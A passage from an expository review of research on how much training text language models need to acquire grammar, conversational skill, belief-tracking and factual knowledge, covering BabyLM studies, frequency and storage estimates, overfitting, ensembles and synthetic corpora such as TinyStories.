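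One explanation involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If a prompt contains *Paris – France*, a later *Paris –* leads such a head to predict *France*. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and others, which found that the induction heads required for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

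Like other checkpoint figures, this one may overstate the text needed. The BabyLM cap of a billion processed words is about 1.3 billion tokens, which is below Olsson and colleagues' range. A BabyLM entry might therefore lack in-context learning because it stopped training too soon, and training longer on the same 100 million words could test this. The lack is still an important difference from current models, since in-context learning is a large part of how people use them.

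### Conversation

A grammatical and true answer can still be a bad one. If someone asks where you went on holiday, *Somewhere* is less helpful than *Spain*. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to give as much information as needed and no more, and to be truthful, relevant and clear. He called these expectations maxims of conversation.

Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025), in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, turned a test for children into 2,250 short dialogues. Each dialogue has a question with one answer that follows a Gricean maxim and one that breaks it. A model passes if it gives the first answer a higher probability per token. They tested four BabyLM designs at each corpus size, as well as OLMo-1B, an open model trained on 3 trillion tokens. The children's scores come from the original 1996 study. All figures are percentages.

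| The answer should be | 10M words, average | 100M words, average | OLMo-1B | Children aged 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative enough | 48 | 58 | 76 | 58 |
| Free of needless information | 47 | 59 | 83 | 78 |
| Truthful | 69 | 74 | 83 | 100 |
| Relevant | 61 | 70 | 84 | 100 |
| Polite | 63 | 64 | 67 | 93 |

With 10 million words, the small models scored at chance on the amount of information, and this was where further text helped them most. Scores on politeness barely improved between 10 million words and 3 trillion tokens. The scoring may be part of the reason, because a model that predicts conversation accurately should sometimes find a rude reply more likely than a polite one. Askari and colleagues make a related point about the amount of information, that a poor answer may score higher because it contains more frequent words.

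The comparison with children is rough. Only eight children took the original test, which had 25 dialogues, and they had to point out the puppet that gave the silly answer. GPT-4 generated most of the models' dialogues, and the researchers corrected them. Still, the models were far behind on relevance, which every child got right every time.

The model designs also rank differently on conversation than on grammar. Among models trained on 100 million words, the causal GPT-2 got 70% overall, the masked LTG-BERT 65% and RoBERTa 58%. On BLiMP, however, LTG-BERT beats causal models of this size by about 10 points. Askari and colleagues suggest that a causal model suits the conversation task because it scores the whole answer as a continuation of the question.

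Small amounts of targeted training can improve some of these skills. In a 2025 study that Charpentier and colleagues summarise, Francesca Padovani and colleagues fine-tuned small models to prefer the real reply over a wrong one in dialogues between children and carers. The models then chose better replies in tests of communication, but their BLiMP and EWoK scores did not change. In another study, a small model wrote stories and trained on a larger model's ratings of them. With fewer than a million tokens of this interaction, it made gains comparable to those of a model trained on 100 million tokens, especially in telling a coherent story and tracking entities.

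Large models have since come much closer to human performance. Askari and colleagues cite a 2024 study of implied meanings in Chinese dialogues, in which GPT-4 matched people and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored about half as well.

### Following what someone believes

Of the abilities in these studies, following a character's beliefs takes the most text to learn. In a false-belief test, Ann puts her keys in the hall and leaves the room, and Tim moves them to the study. The model must predict where Ann will look. The answer is the hall, because she doesn't know Tim moved them. In the true-belief version, she watches Tim move them, so the answer is the study.

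In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, a later family of open models, on 192 variants of such stories. They compared the probabilities each checkpoint gave the two locations, so guessing scores 50%. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens of training and stayed above it, but took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance on the belief stories.

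Even that description is generous to the model, as its scores at the end of pretraining show. The table gives them beside those of the other sizes, in percent. Half the stories end with *Ann goes to get the keys from the…* and half with *Ann thinks the keys are in the…*

| Story | Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | *goes to get* | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
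| False belief | *thinks* | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief | *goes to get* | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief | *thinks* | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

With the *goes to get* wording, the 7-billion-parameter model almost always predicts the keys' current location, whether or not Ann saw them move. It averages 57% over all four rows but only 30% on the false-belief stories, where people score 83%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call its behaviour on these stories erratic and note that its false-belief scores get worse during training. 300 billion tokens is therefore a minimum for a weak and unstable effect.

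The larger models do well on false beliefs partly because of the word *thinks*. In ordinary text, *Ann thinks* often introduces something false, and a model that has learned this will name the place where the keys are not. That helps with false beliefs and hurts with true ones, which is the pattern in the 13- and 32-billion columns. To test this explanation, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took the version of the 7-billion model trained to follow instructions and measured how its internal states differed between the *thinks* and *goes to get* wordings. When they added that difference to its internal states as it read a *goes to get* story, its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as if the story had contained *thinks*.

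Dividing 300 billion by 25 billion does not show that following beliefs takes twelve times as much text as grammar. As with Pythia, the early checkpoints of a long run do not show how little text could have taught the model grammar, and ELC-BERT reached the same 80% from a corpus of 10 million words. Other large runs learn grammar just as slowly. Yamaguchi and colleagues' models made most of their BLiMP gains in the first 20 to 30 billion tokens. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes another run, in which the model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, but its scores on commonsense and mathematics tests did not show a matching change.

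The figure for beliefs also comes from checkpoints. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not train a model to convergence on a smaller corpus to see whether it would pass the belief stories. But the checkpoints do show that performance on grammar stabilizes long before performance on those stories.

Across 17 models from six families, those trained after pretraining to follow instructions did better than the base models, particularly on false beliefs with the *goes to get* wording. Further training for reasoning raised the overall score but lowered the score on those false-belief tests. The largest commercial models had matched adults on a range of such tests by 2024, according to a study by James Strachan and others that Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite.

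## Why knowledge should need more text than grammar

Models keep gaining factual and practical knowledge long after their grammar scores level off. The simplest explanation is that grammar is present in every sentence of a text, while most facts appear rarely, if at all.

### Counting occurrences

The imbalance is already visible in single words. Kornai (2021), in *Vocabulary*, counted 61,000 different words in the 9.6-million-word spoken part of the British National Corpus. The 100 most common make up 58.6% of the text, and only 22 of those are content words, even if prepositions count as content words. The remaining words occur about 4 million times in total, or 66 times each on average. Most occur far less often than that, because word frequency drops steeply from the most common word down (a pattern called Zipf's law).

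The same counting works for grammar and facts. Suppose sentences average 10 words, between the 7 to 9 in the child-oriented corpora that Yang and colleagues built and the 23 in their Wikipedia text. Suppose also that every sentence contains one case of agreement, that a rarer construction occurs in 0.07% of sentences (roughly their rate for informative reflexives), and that a particular fact is stated once per billion words. If a corpus contains λ occurrences of an item on average, and the occurrences are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of none as e^(−λ).

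| Corpus | Cases of agreement | Cases of the rarer construction | Expected mentions of the fact | Chance of no mention of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 1 million | 700 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 100 million words | 10 million | 7,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 10 billion words | 1 billion | 700,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The chance that the smallest corpus lacks the construction is e^(−700), which is effectively zero. A corpus needs 3 billion words to have a 95% chance of containing the fact at least once, several times as many as a well-read twenty-year-old has encountered. Real text requires more words than the formula predicts, because mentions cluster. An article about a town may repeat a fact five times while no other article mentions it.

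New facts also keep turning up as a corpus grows. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ranked 65,026 academic concepts by frequency and found that frequency falls roughly as 1/rank^1.23. If a model learns a concept after reading about it a fixed number of times, the number of concepts it knows grows as the corpus size to the power 1/1.23, so ten times as much text teaches it about 6.5 times as many. Its average score over the concepts should therefore keep rising until it has learned the whole list.

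As a body of text grows, it seems to stop adding new grammatical constructions sooner than new words. *Production vs Perception* (2021) used a program to extract both from samples of 100,000 to 2 million words. The vocabulary grew much faster than the set of constructions, which mostly levelled off. Dunn (2022) also found that vocabulary grew faster than grammar.

### How much there is to store

Speakers may also need to store far less information about grammar than about vocabulary. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how many bits an English-speaking adult must have learned, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. For each kind of knowledge, they subtracted the learner's uncertainty after learning from the uncertainty before it, aiming only for the right order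 of magnitude.

| Knowledge | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Forms of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |

The estimate for word meanings assumes a space with 300 dimensions. Learning a word narrows its meaning from the whole space to a small region, which takes about one bit per dimension, so 40,000 words take about 12 million bits. The lower bound assumes that a child already has 40,000 meanings and only has to match them to words. There are 40,000! ways to do that, so the lower bound is log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits.

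For syntax, they calculated what a speaker needs to know to parse English sentences. Three words can group in two ways, as in *Bill [met John]* and *[Jill's sister] cried*, so choosing the right grouping takes one bit. A sentence of l words has C(l − 1) possible binary trees, where

C(n) = (1 / (n + 1)) · (2n choose n)

An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible binary parse trees, so picking one takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the information needed to learn syntax by adding up these bits for 111 textbook sentences, treating them as sharing almost no structure. The total, 697 bits, is slightly more than their estimate for two word meanings. A child who learned syntax in five years would need to learn one bit every two or three days.

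This figure leaves out much of what grammar tests cover. A tree shows only how words group together. *The boy said the girl likes herself* and *The boy said the girl likes himself* have the same tree, so the 697 bits don't include the rule that makes only the first grammatical. The calculation also assumes the learner already knows that sentences form binary trees, which is part of what the poverty of the stimulus debate is about.

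Grammar comes out much larger when linguists describe it as a stock of constructions. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (Van Eecke, 2026) produces grammars with tens of thousands of constructions. At only ten bits each, 20,000 constructions would take 200,000 bits, nearly 300 times the estimate for syntax.

How many of those bits count as grammar depends on the theory. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) describes frameworks that place syntactic information inside words, such as which other words a verb can occur with. *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions* reviews evidence against a clean split between stored words and combining rules. Kornai estimates that words carry about 85% of the information, which leaves 15% for everything else, while Mollica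 and Piantadosi estimate that syntax makes up less than 0.01%. But Kornai may mean the information in a message, and Mollica and Piantadosi mean what a speaker stores.

Mollica and Piantadosi also assume that an ordinary adult can parse every sentence correctly, which may overestimate speakers. In *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax* (2024), adult native speakers averaged 97% on control questions, but their individual scores on each of three constructions ranged from 0% to 100%.

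The estimate of 12 million bits for word meanings is also disputed. *How much information is in a language?*, a post on a personal website, argues that many meanings don't exist in a child's mind before language does, and that a simple space probably couldn't hold them all. If so, the true figure is probably higher.

The ranking of these estimates is much more certain than the numbers themselves. Even if constructions took 200,000 bits, that would be a sixtieth of the best guess for word meanings, and none of these estimates includes facts about the world. The difference matters for training because sentences share their grammar. Every sentence with agreement is evidence for the same rule, while a sentence about one person's birthplace is hardly any evidence about another's.

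### How often a model has to read a fact

Several studies have compared how often a fact appears in the training text with whether the model can recall it. A 2023 study by Kandpal and others, as summarised by Smith and colleagues, found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of training documents that mention the relevant person, place or thing.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models themselves on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they could count the mentions of each fact directly. They counted the sentences that named both things a fact connects, such as *Boeing 747* and its manufacturer. They then tested each model on statements with different answers, and took the statement to which it gave the highest probability as its answer.

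Accuracy was 26–33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79–89% on the rest. The larger models (around 400 million parameters) were more accurate than smaller ones of the same design on the rarer facts, but not consistently on the more frequent ones. A fact with 1,024 mentions in 5 billion tokens would have about 27 mentions in a corpus of 100 million words, and about three in one of 10 million. Many of the facts these models got right would therefore be rare in a BabyLM corpus.

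There was no sharp threshold at which a model learned a fact. Christoph and colleagues fitted the chance of a right answer after x mentions with

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α is higher for models that learn more from each mention. For the smaller Llama design, α is 0.103, which gives 12% with no mentions, 31% with 10 and 45% with 100. The 12% probably reflects educated guesses and mentions that the count missed. At 1,000 mentions the curve gives only 57%, well below the 89% that this model scored on the most frequent facts, so the formula is a poor guide at the top of the range.

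Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, by asking 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checking the answers against databases. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(α · log₁₀P + β · log₁₀S + γ)

Here quality is the accuracy of the references on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function. P and S explain 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works on a topic add about 0.08 to quality, while ten times as many parameters add 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families.

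One proposed explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with each other. On this account, frequent mentions strengthen a concept's signal, and a larger network has less interference. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The number of works on a topic is also an indirect measure of exposure, because a topic with more papers has more references to know.

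*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a smaller study of 100 bibliographic records, found a similar pattern. A model's output was on average about 72% more accurate for papers with more than the median of 818 citations than for the others.

These are all correlations, and famous facts may also be easier to guess. *Facts in Stats* (2025) avoided that problem by adding invented facts during pretraining and tracking the probability the model gave them. The model learned each fact through many small gains, which faded unless the text repeated the fact. Ten mentions scattered over 10 billion words may therefore teach a model less than ten mentions close together.

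A model can also retain part of a fact that it can no longer answer questions about. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on twenty facts in sequence. Whether a fact survived depended mainly on the training data for later facts. Training on a fact raised its log-probability, and a median of 69% of that rise remained when the model could no longer answer any test question about the fact. Counting right answers can therefore understate what a model has learned, though fine-tuning on single facts differs greatly from pretraining.

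### What text leaves out

Some knowledge may be rare in text because people learn it elsewhere, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for common sense. In one of Kornai's examples, a ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of styrofoam, and the reader has to work out that "it" is the table. If "it" was made of steel, "it" is the ball. Anyone who has handled both materials knows that styrofoam breaks more easily than steel, so writers have little reason to explain this.

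Some of the earlier results fit this account. Yamaguchi and colleagues' billion-parameter model did much better on science questions than on practical physical knowledge, although the tests differ and educational pages favour science. The Chinese BabyLM track on written characters gives a cleaner case, because a reader can see a character's parts and hear which characters sound alike, while a model trained only on text cannot. The winning team made up for this by adding sentences, so text can supply at least some of what perception normally provides.

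Yang and colleagues note that blind children can acquire language, so sight isn't necessary for it. But those children still hear, touch and act, so they are weak evidence about a learner that has only text. A lack of perception also can't explain why models are slow to learn where someone was born, since people mostly learn that through language too.

The perception account is hard to separate from the frequency account. If writers rarely mention that steel is hard, the frequency account also predicts that models will learn it late. If models learned physical facts later than other facts that appear equally often in text, that would favor the perception account, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

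### Findings that the accounts leave open

Frequency doesn't reliably predict which constructions a model learns first. Yang and colleagues' 100-million-word corpus has about 25,000 questions that show which auxiliary moves, based on the rate they give for such questions, but their transformers didn't learn the rule. Phrases like *a beautiful five days* are about a tenth as common in a BabyLM corpus of the same size, yet transformers trained on it usually picked the correct version.

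Quantifiers pose a similar problem. *More than* and *at least* are common, but even RoBERTa-base often chose the wrong one. If the difference between them depends on what speakers imply, more examples of the same words might not reveal it.

A rule that takes few bits to describe can still be hard to find. Mollica and Piantadosi's 697 bits specify one system out of about 10^210 possibilities. If the sentences a learner reads fit two of those systems equally well, reading more sentences of the same kind won't help the learner choose between them.

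Some constructions, by contrast, need very few examples. For the reflexive after *it's*, adding about 30 sentences made a large difference. Unless the model learned only a short word pattern, related sentences may have already taught it most of what it needed. Related sentences don't help a model learn an arbitrary fact in this way, which may be why Christoph and colleagues' models were still unreliable on facts mentioned hundreds of times.

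Rare facts also don't seem to explain all of the late gains in understanding. Google's T5 did nearly as well on GLUE and SuperGLUE after training repeatedly on about 100 million words as after a single pass through a far larger corpus. Repetition gives a model more practice with the facts in its corpus but can't supply facts the corpus never mentions, so those tasks can't depend much on rare facts, at least when a model also has plenty of labelled examples.

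*MemoReason* (2026) tests the link between frequency and reading more directly. It replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, answered questions about them. If familiarity from training explained the drop, performance should have fallen most on documents whose original names were mentioned frequently. The correlation between name frequency and the drop was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. Name frequency is only a rough measure of how well a model knows the related facts, so training exposure could still matter.

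The belief stories fit these accounts least well. A story about Ann's keys uses common words and simple sentences, and includes every fact the reader needs. The reader still has to keep Ann's view of the room separate from what is true in the story. Frequency, storage and perception do not clearly explain why models learn to do this so late.

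## Model size, repeated passes and kind of text on a fixed budget

Two models trained on 100 million words can learn very different amounts, depending on the size of the network, the number of passes over the text and the kind of text used. These choices affect grammar and knowledge to different degrees.

### Networks that are too large for their corpus

A large network trained on little text can overfit by memorising passages, so that its predictions improve on the training text but get worse on other text. Developers of web-scale models avoid this by adding text whenever they enlarge the network, but a fixed text budget rules that out.

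Serdar Gülbahar, Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser measured where overfitting sets in for *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*. They trained ordinary 12-layer causal transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 25, 50 and 100 million words of BabyLM text, always for ten passes. Besides BLiMP, they used two tests that depend more on meaning:

- **COMPS** pairs a true statement about a thing with a false one, such as *A robin has wings* and *A hammer has wings* (an invented example). Guessing scores 50%.
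- **LAMBADA** requires the last word of a passage, which a reader can work out only from the passage as a whole. A model passes if the right word is among its five most probable ones.

BLiMP scores rose with network size and then levelled off, and the clearest declines came in large networks trained on the least text. With 50 or 100 million words, COMPS scores kept rising at sizes where BLiMP scores had already levelled off. Error on the training text fell steadily as the networks grew, even when their scores dropped, which suggests that the large networks were overfitting rather than failing to converge.

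Gülbahar and colleagues suggest that COMPS depends on memorised links between things and their properties, and that extra parameters give a network more room to store them. This would fit Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that word meanings take far more storage than syntax, but the sweep doesn't test the explanation directly.

Averaged over the three tests, the best standard network had about 29 million parameters when trained on 10 million words and 1.2 billion when trained on 100 million. The sweep included no larger networks, so the best size for 100 million words may be higher. Repeating the sweep on ClimbMix, a curated mixture of web text, gave similar best sizes.

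Zhang and colleagues' MiniBERTas all had 125 million parameters, except at the smallest corpus size. If the results for causal models also hold for masked models, which none of these studies tested, 125 million parameters was too many for 10 million words and too few to store much of what 100 million words contain.

### Why a very small transformer is mostly vocabulary

Every transformer has a table that turns each token into a list of H numbers, called its embedding. Many, including these, have a second table of the same size that turns the network's final state back into a score for each token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the two tables take 2VH parameters. The layers in between consist mainly of matrices whose size grows with H², so halving H halves the tables but cuts the layers to about a quarter.

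In this sweep V was 32,768, which gives the following split. (The sizes in the first row are calculated from the others.)

| H | Two vocabulary tables | Twelve layers | Share in the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 17 million | 7 million | 70% |
| 384 | 25 million | 16 million | 61% |
| 3,072 | 201 million | 1,021 million | 16% |

Only the layers combine information from different words, so a small network has little capacity left for working out how a sentence fits together. One remedy is to factorise the embeddings. Each token gets a shorter list of E numbers, which a single matrix shared by all tokens expands to H numbers. The tables then take 2(VE + EH) parameters. With H at 384 and E at 192, that is 12.7 million instead of 25 million. The smaller network scored 70.1% on BLiMP, against 69.0% for the full-sized one, but it scored slightly lower on COMPS.

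The other remedy is to reuse parameters. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own parameters, so more computation per token means more parameters and a greater risk of overfitting. Gülbahar and colleagues' RecursiveGPT applies one shared layer R times:

h⁽ʳ⁾ = F(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1 to R

h is the internal state for a token and F is the shared layer. Each step has only a few parameters of its own, which rescale the state. With R at 16, a network of 28 million parameters does as much computation per token as a standard network of about 236 million. Training it on 10 million words took 21 minutes on one A100 processor, compared with 9 minutes for the standard network.

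The table gives scores in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Words | Network | Parameters | Passes | BLiMP | COMPS | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Standard | 29 million | 10 | 70.1 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| 10 million | Standard | 29 million | 146 | 63.1 | 51.3 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | RecursiveGPT | 28 million | 10 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 13.5 |
| 100 million | Standard | 1,220 million | 10 | 79.7 | 60.7 | 50.0 |
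| 100 million | Standard | 1,220 million | 50 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 36.7 |
| 100 million | RecursiveGPT | 124 million | 10 | 80.1 | 58.7 | 47.0 |
| 100 million | RecursiveGPT-Large | 404 million | 10 | 80.7 | 60.3 | 50.8 |

At 100 million words, the smaller RecursiveGPT matched the standard network on BLiMP with a tenth of the parameters, but it scored two points lower on COMPS and three points lower on LAMBADA. Tripling its parameters recovered most of that loss. In this comparison, too, it took fewer parameters to match the standard network on grammar than on knowledge.

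Recursion, which applies the same layer repeatedly, improves scores much less than adding text does. Going from 10 to 100 million words adds about 10 points on BLiMP and 37 on LAMBADA, while recursion adds about one point on each. At 10 million words, using more than 16 repetitions slightly lowered the average score, probably because a layer applied many times amplifies small errors and becomes hard to train.

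RecursiveGPT scored 72.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words under the BabyLM rules, and AMLM, the 2025 winner in that track, scored 71.4%. AMLM did better on entity tracking, with 44.2% to RecursiveGPT's 24.5%, but Gülbahar and colleagues distrust that test because GPT-BERT does better on it after 10 million words than after 100 million.

### Repeated passes and unlimited computing

The rows with 146 and 50 passes show whether a standard network can make up for a shortage of text by training on it repeatedly. The network did worse on every test in both cases, losing 7 points on BLiMP in one and 13 on LAMBADA in the other. But ELC-BERT did well after thousands of passes. Its masked training, which changes the words to be predicted on each pass, may explain part of the difference.

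Regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a network from memorising, is probably another factor. Gülbahar and colleagues did not retune the settings for every combination of network and corpus, so the longer runs may have needed stronger regularisation.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, studied how far such restraint can go when text is scarce but computing is not. They trained causal models on 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, and measured their loss on text kept out of training. Loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.75 means a perplexity of about 43, and a loss of 3.43 means about 31.

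With the usual settings, loss started to rise after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. Developers normally set its strength to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2.

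Once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size, larger models were always better. Their losses fitted the curve

L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the network roughly halves its distance from 3.43, but on this curve no network gets below that value. The decline that Gülbahar and colleagues found in large networks may therefore come partly from their settings, since they kept weight decay at 0.1 for the layers.

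Even with strong regularisation, the best number of passes was only 8 or 16, which leaves most of an unlimited computing budget unused. Kim and colleagues used the remaining computing to train ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of passages, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the curve predicts for any single model.

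To express the gains in amounts of text, they estimated how much more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best size | 3.75 | 1× |
| One regularised model, 1.4 billion parameters | – | 2.1× |
| One regularised model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.3× |
| Five regularised models, 1.4 billion parameters each | – | 3.75× |
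| Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 3.17 | 5.2× |

A single model can keep most of an ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of the generated and real text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

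### Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest, applies the same idea to a corpus within the BabyLM range. Participants get 100 million tokens of web text, about 75 million words, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One of its tracks has almost no limit on computing. The first entry, on 26 February 2026, was a single model with 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 3.402. The next day, an ensemble of eight such models reduced the loss to 3.264.

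On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, had matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens. On 23 April, a 68-hour run on 32 H100 processors lowered the record in the unlimited track to 3.001.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further in June with a cheaper way to build an ensemble:

1. Train a network with a learning rate that starts high and falls to almost nothing every two passes, and save a copy at the end of each cycle. The high rate moves the network away from its last solution, so the copies differ from one another.
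2. After a warm-up, train each new copy to match the probabilities given by the previous copy as well as the actual next tokens. Those probabilities also contain information about which wrong tokens were nearly right.
3. Combine the copies into a weighted average, p(x) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x), with weights chosen to minimise the loss on a separate sample of text.

The weighting favours copies that make different mistakes. When Mandal and colleagues limited the ensemble to eight copies, it included only two of the eight best individual copies. With 256 passes in total, the method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.028 without the second step. With 960 passes, it reached 2.987. A standard model would need about 13 times as much text to match that. Those 960 passes total 96 billion tokens, more than twice the number in RoBERTa's corpus.

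On a small computing budget, an ensemble helps only if its members share most of their training. With a budget of four passes, a single model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365, while an ensemble of four models trained separately for one pass each had a loss of 3.687. Combining four copies saved during the last pass of a single run did best, at 3.326. With a budget of one pass, combining four copies saved near the end gave a loss of 3.765, compared with 3.802 for the usual single model.

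Both projects used loss to develop their methods, then tested them on ARC-Easy, PIQA and SciQ, which cover school science and practical knowledge. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble did about 9% better on average than their best unregularised model. The next table compares the results from 100 million tokens with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues' billion-parameter model, which was trained on a thousand times as much text.

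| Test | Eight separate models, 100 million tokens | *q0*, 256 passes | *q0*, 960 passes | Yamaguchi and colleagues, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 47.8 | 48.7 | 49.5 | 60.4 |
| PIQA | 67.0 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 65.9 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 72.4 |

The differences among the first three columns are small relative to the standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points. The last column is only loosely comparable because the two groups may have set up the tests differently. Still, on two of the three tests, ensembles trained heavily on 100 million tokens did at least as well as one smaller model trained on 100 billion. They trail by 11 points on ARC-Easy, which may depend more on facts that a small corpus doesn't contain.

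The tenfold figure for Slowrun is therefore a result about prediction, with some support from knowledge tests. It isn't evidence about grammar, because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found that loss is a poor guide to syntax among models trained on the same amount of text. The figure does weaken any fixed estimate of how many words understanding requires, since the estimate depends on how much computing a developer spends on each word. The methods are also very different from how a child learns, since a child does not learn the same language hundreds of times and average the results.

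### TinyStories and the model that wrote it

Changing the text takes less computation than training an ensemble. The best-known example is TinyStories, a collection of short stories that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research published in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories using only words that three- and four-year-olds usually understand. The collection has about 450 million words but only about 250,000 distinct ones, compared with 1.7 million in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent, consistent stories from it, while models of that size trained on ordinary text struggle to stay coherent for even a few sentences.

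TinyStories is good evidence that a few million parameters can hold enough English to tell a simple story, but weak evidence about how much text a learner needs. The result is often taken to mean that a small model can learn language from a small amount of simple text, but the stories come from models trained on hundreds of billions of words or more. Kim and colleagues' experiment with generated text shows that a model can pass on much of what it has learned through the text it writes. A small model trained on TinyStories therefore benefits from GPT-4's training corpus, which isn't counted in the small model's total.

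### Simple text and predictable text

It is also unclear whether simplicity makes the stories easy to learn from. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) separates two meanings of "simple". Text can be easy for a person to read, or it can be statistically predictable, with the same sequences of words recurring often.

They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write two collections of stories from nearly the same template. One was for children, in the style of TinyStories, and the other was for adults, with vocabulary from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. By a standard formula, the children's stories were at a second-grade reading level and the adult stories at a ninth- or tenth-grade level. They trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters (not counting embeddings) for ten passes over about a billion tokens of each collection, and a 70-billion-parameter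 Llama model rated the coherence of what the small models wrote.

The adult vocabulary did not hurt the models' performance. The 33-million-parameter models trained on adult stories scored about as high as the 70-billion-parameter Llama when continuing the opening of an adult story. They also exceeded 85 out of 100 for coherence after a single pass through their training text, sooner than the models trained on children's stories. Part of that lead may come from the training text, since the judge had rated the adult stories 94 and the children's stories 90.

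Predictability tracked the coherence of a model's output better than readability did. For each corpus, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick counted the different three-token sequences in a sample and divided the coherence of the model's output by the coherence of its training text. The ratio was near 1 for all the machine-written collections, which repeat many sequences, and clearly lower for web text, which repeats few. FineWeb, a web corpus, is about as hard to read as the adult stories, so readability can't account for the gap. But the corpora fall into two groups, machine-written and natural, so any other difference between them could also explain the pattern.

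Models trained on predictable text did well only on that kind of text, and their coherence fell sharply when they continued an opening from a different collection. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that a small model's fluency on the kind of story it was trained on can give a misleading impression of its general ability.

Paraskeva and colleagues found a similar disadvantage in grammar tests. The table compares the percentage scores of their 91-million-parameter models, each trained on 160 million tokens from one of the two corpora.

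| Test | BabyLM corpus | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 73 | 62 |
| One determiner–noun agreement paradigm (*this cat*, not *this cats*) | 98 | 80 |
| Agreement past another noun (*A friend of the boys laughs*, not *laugh*) | 69 | 40 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 87 | 88 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 87 | 87 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 56 | 56 |

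They attribute the BLiMP gap to the limited vocabulary and repetitive structure of TinyStories. BLiMP's vocabulary probably widens the gap, because words like *casserole* and *glacier* must be rare in stories for three-year-olds. The two models score about the same on the understanding tasks, where fine-tuning on labelled examples may have made up for what the stories lack. Results also varied more between training runs on TinyStories, which makes small differences there hard to interpret.

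### Speech to children

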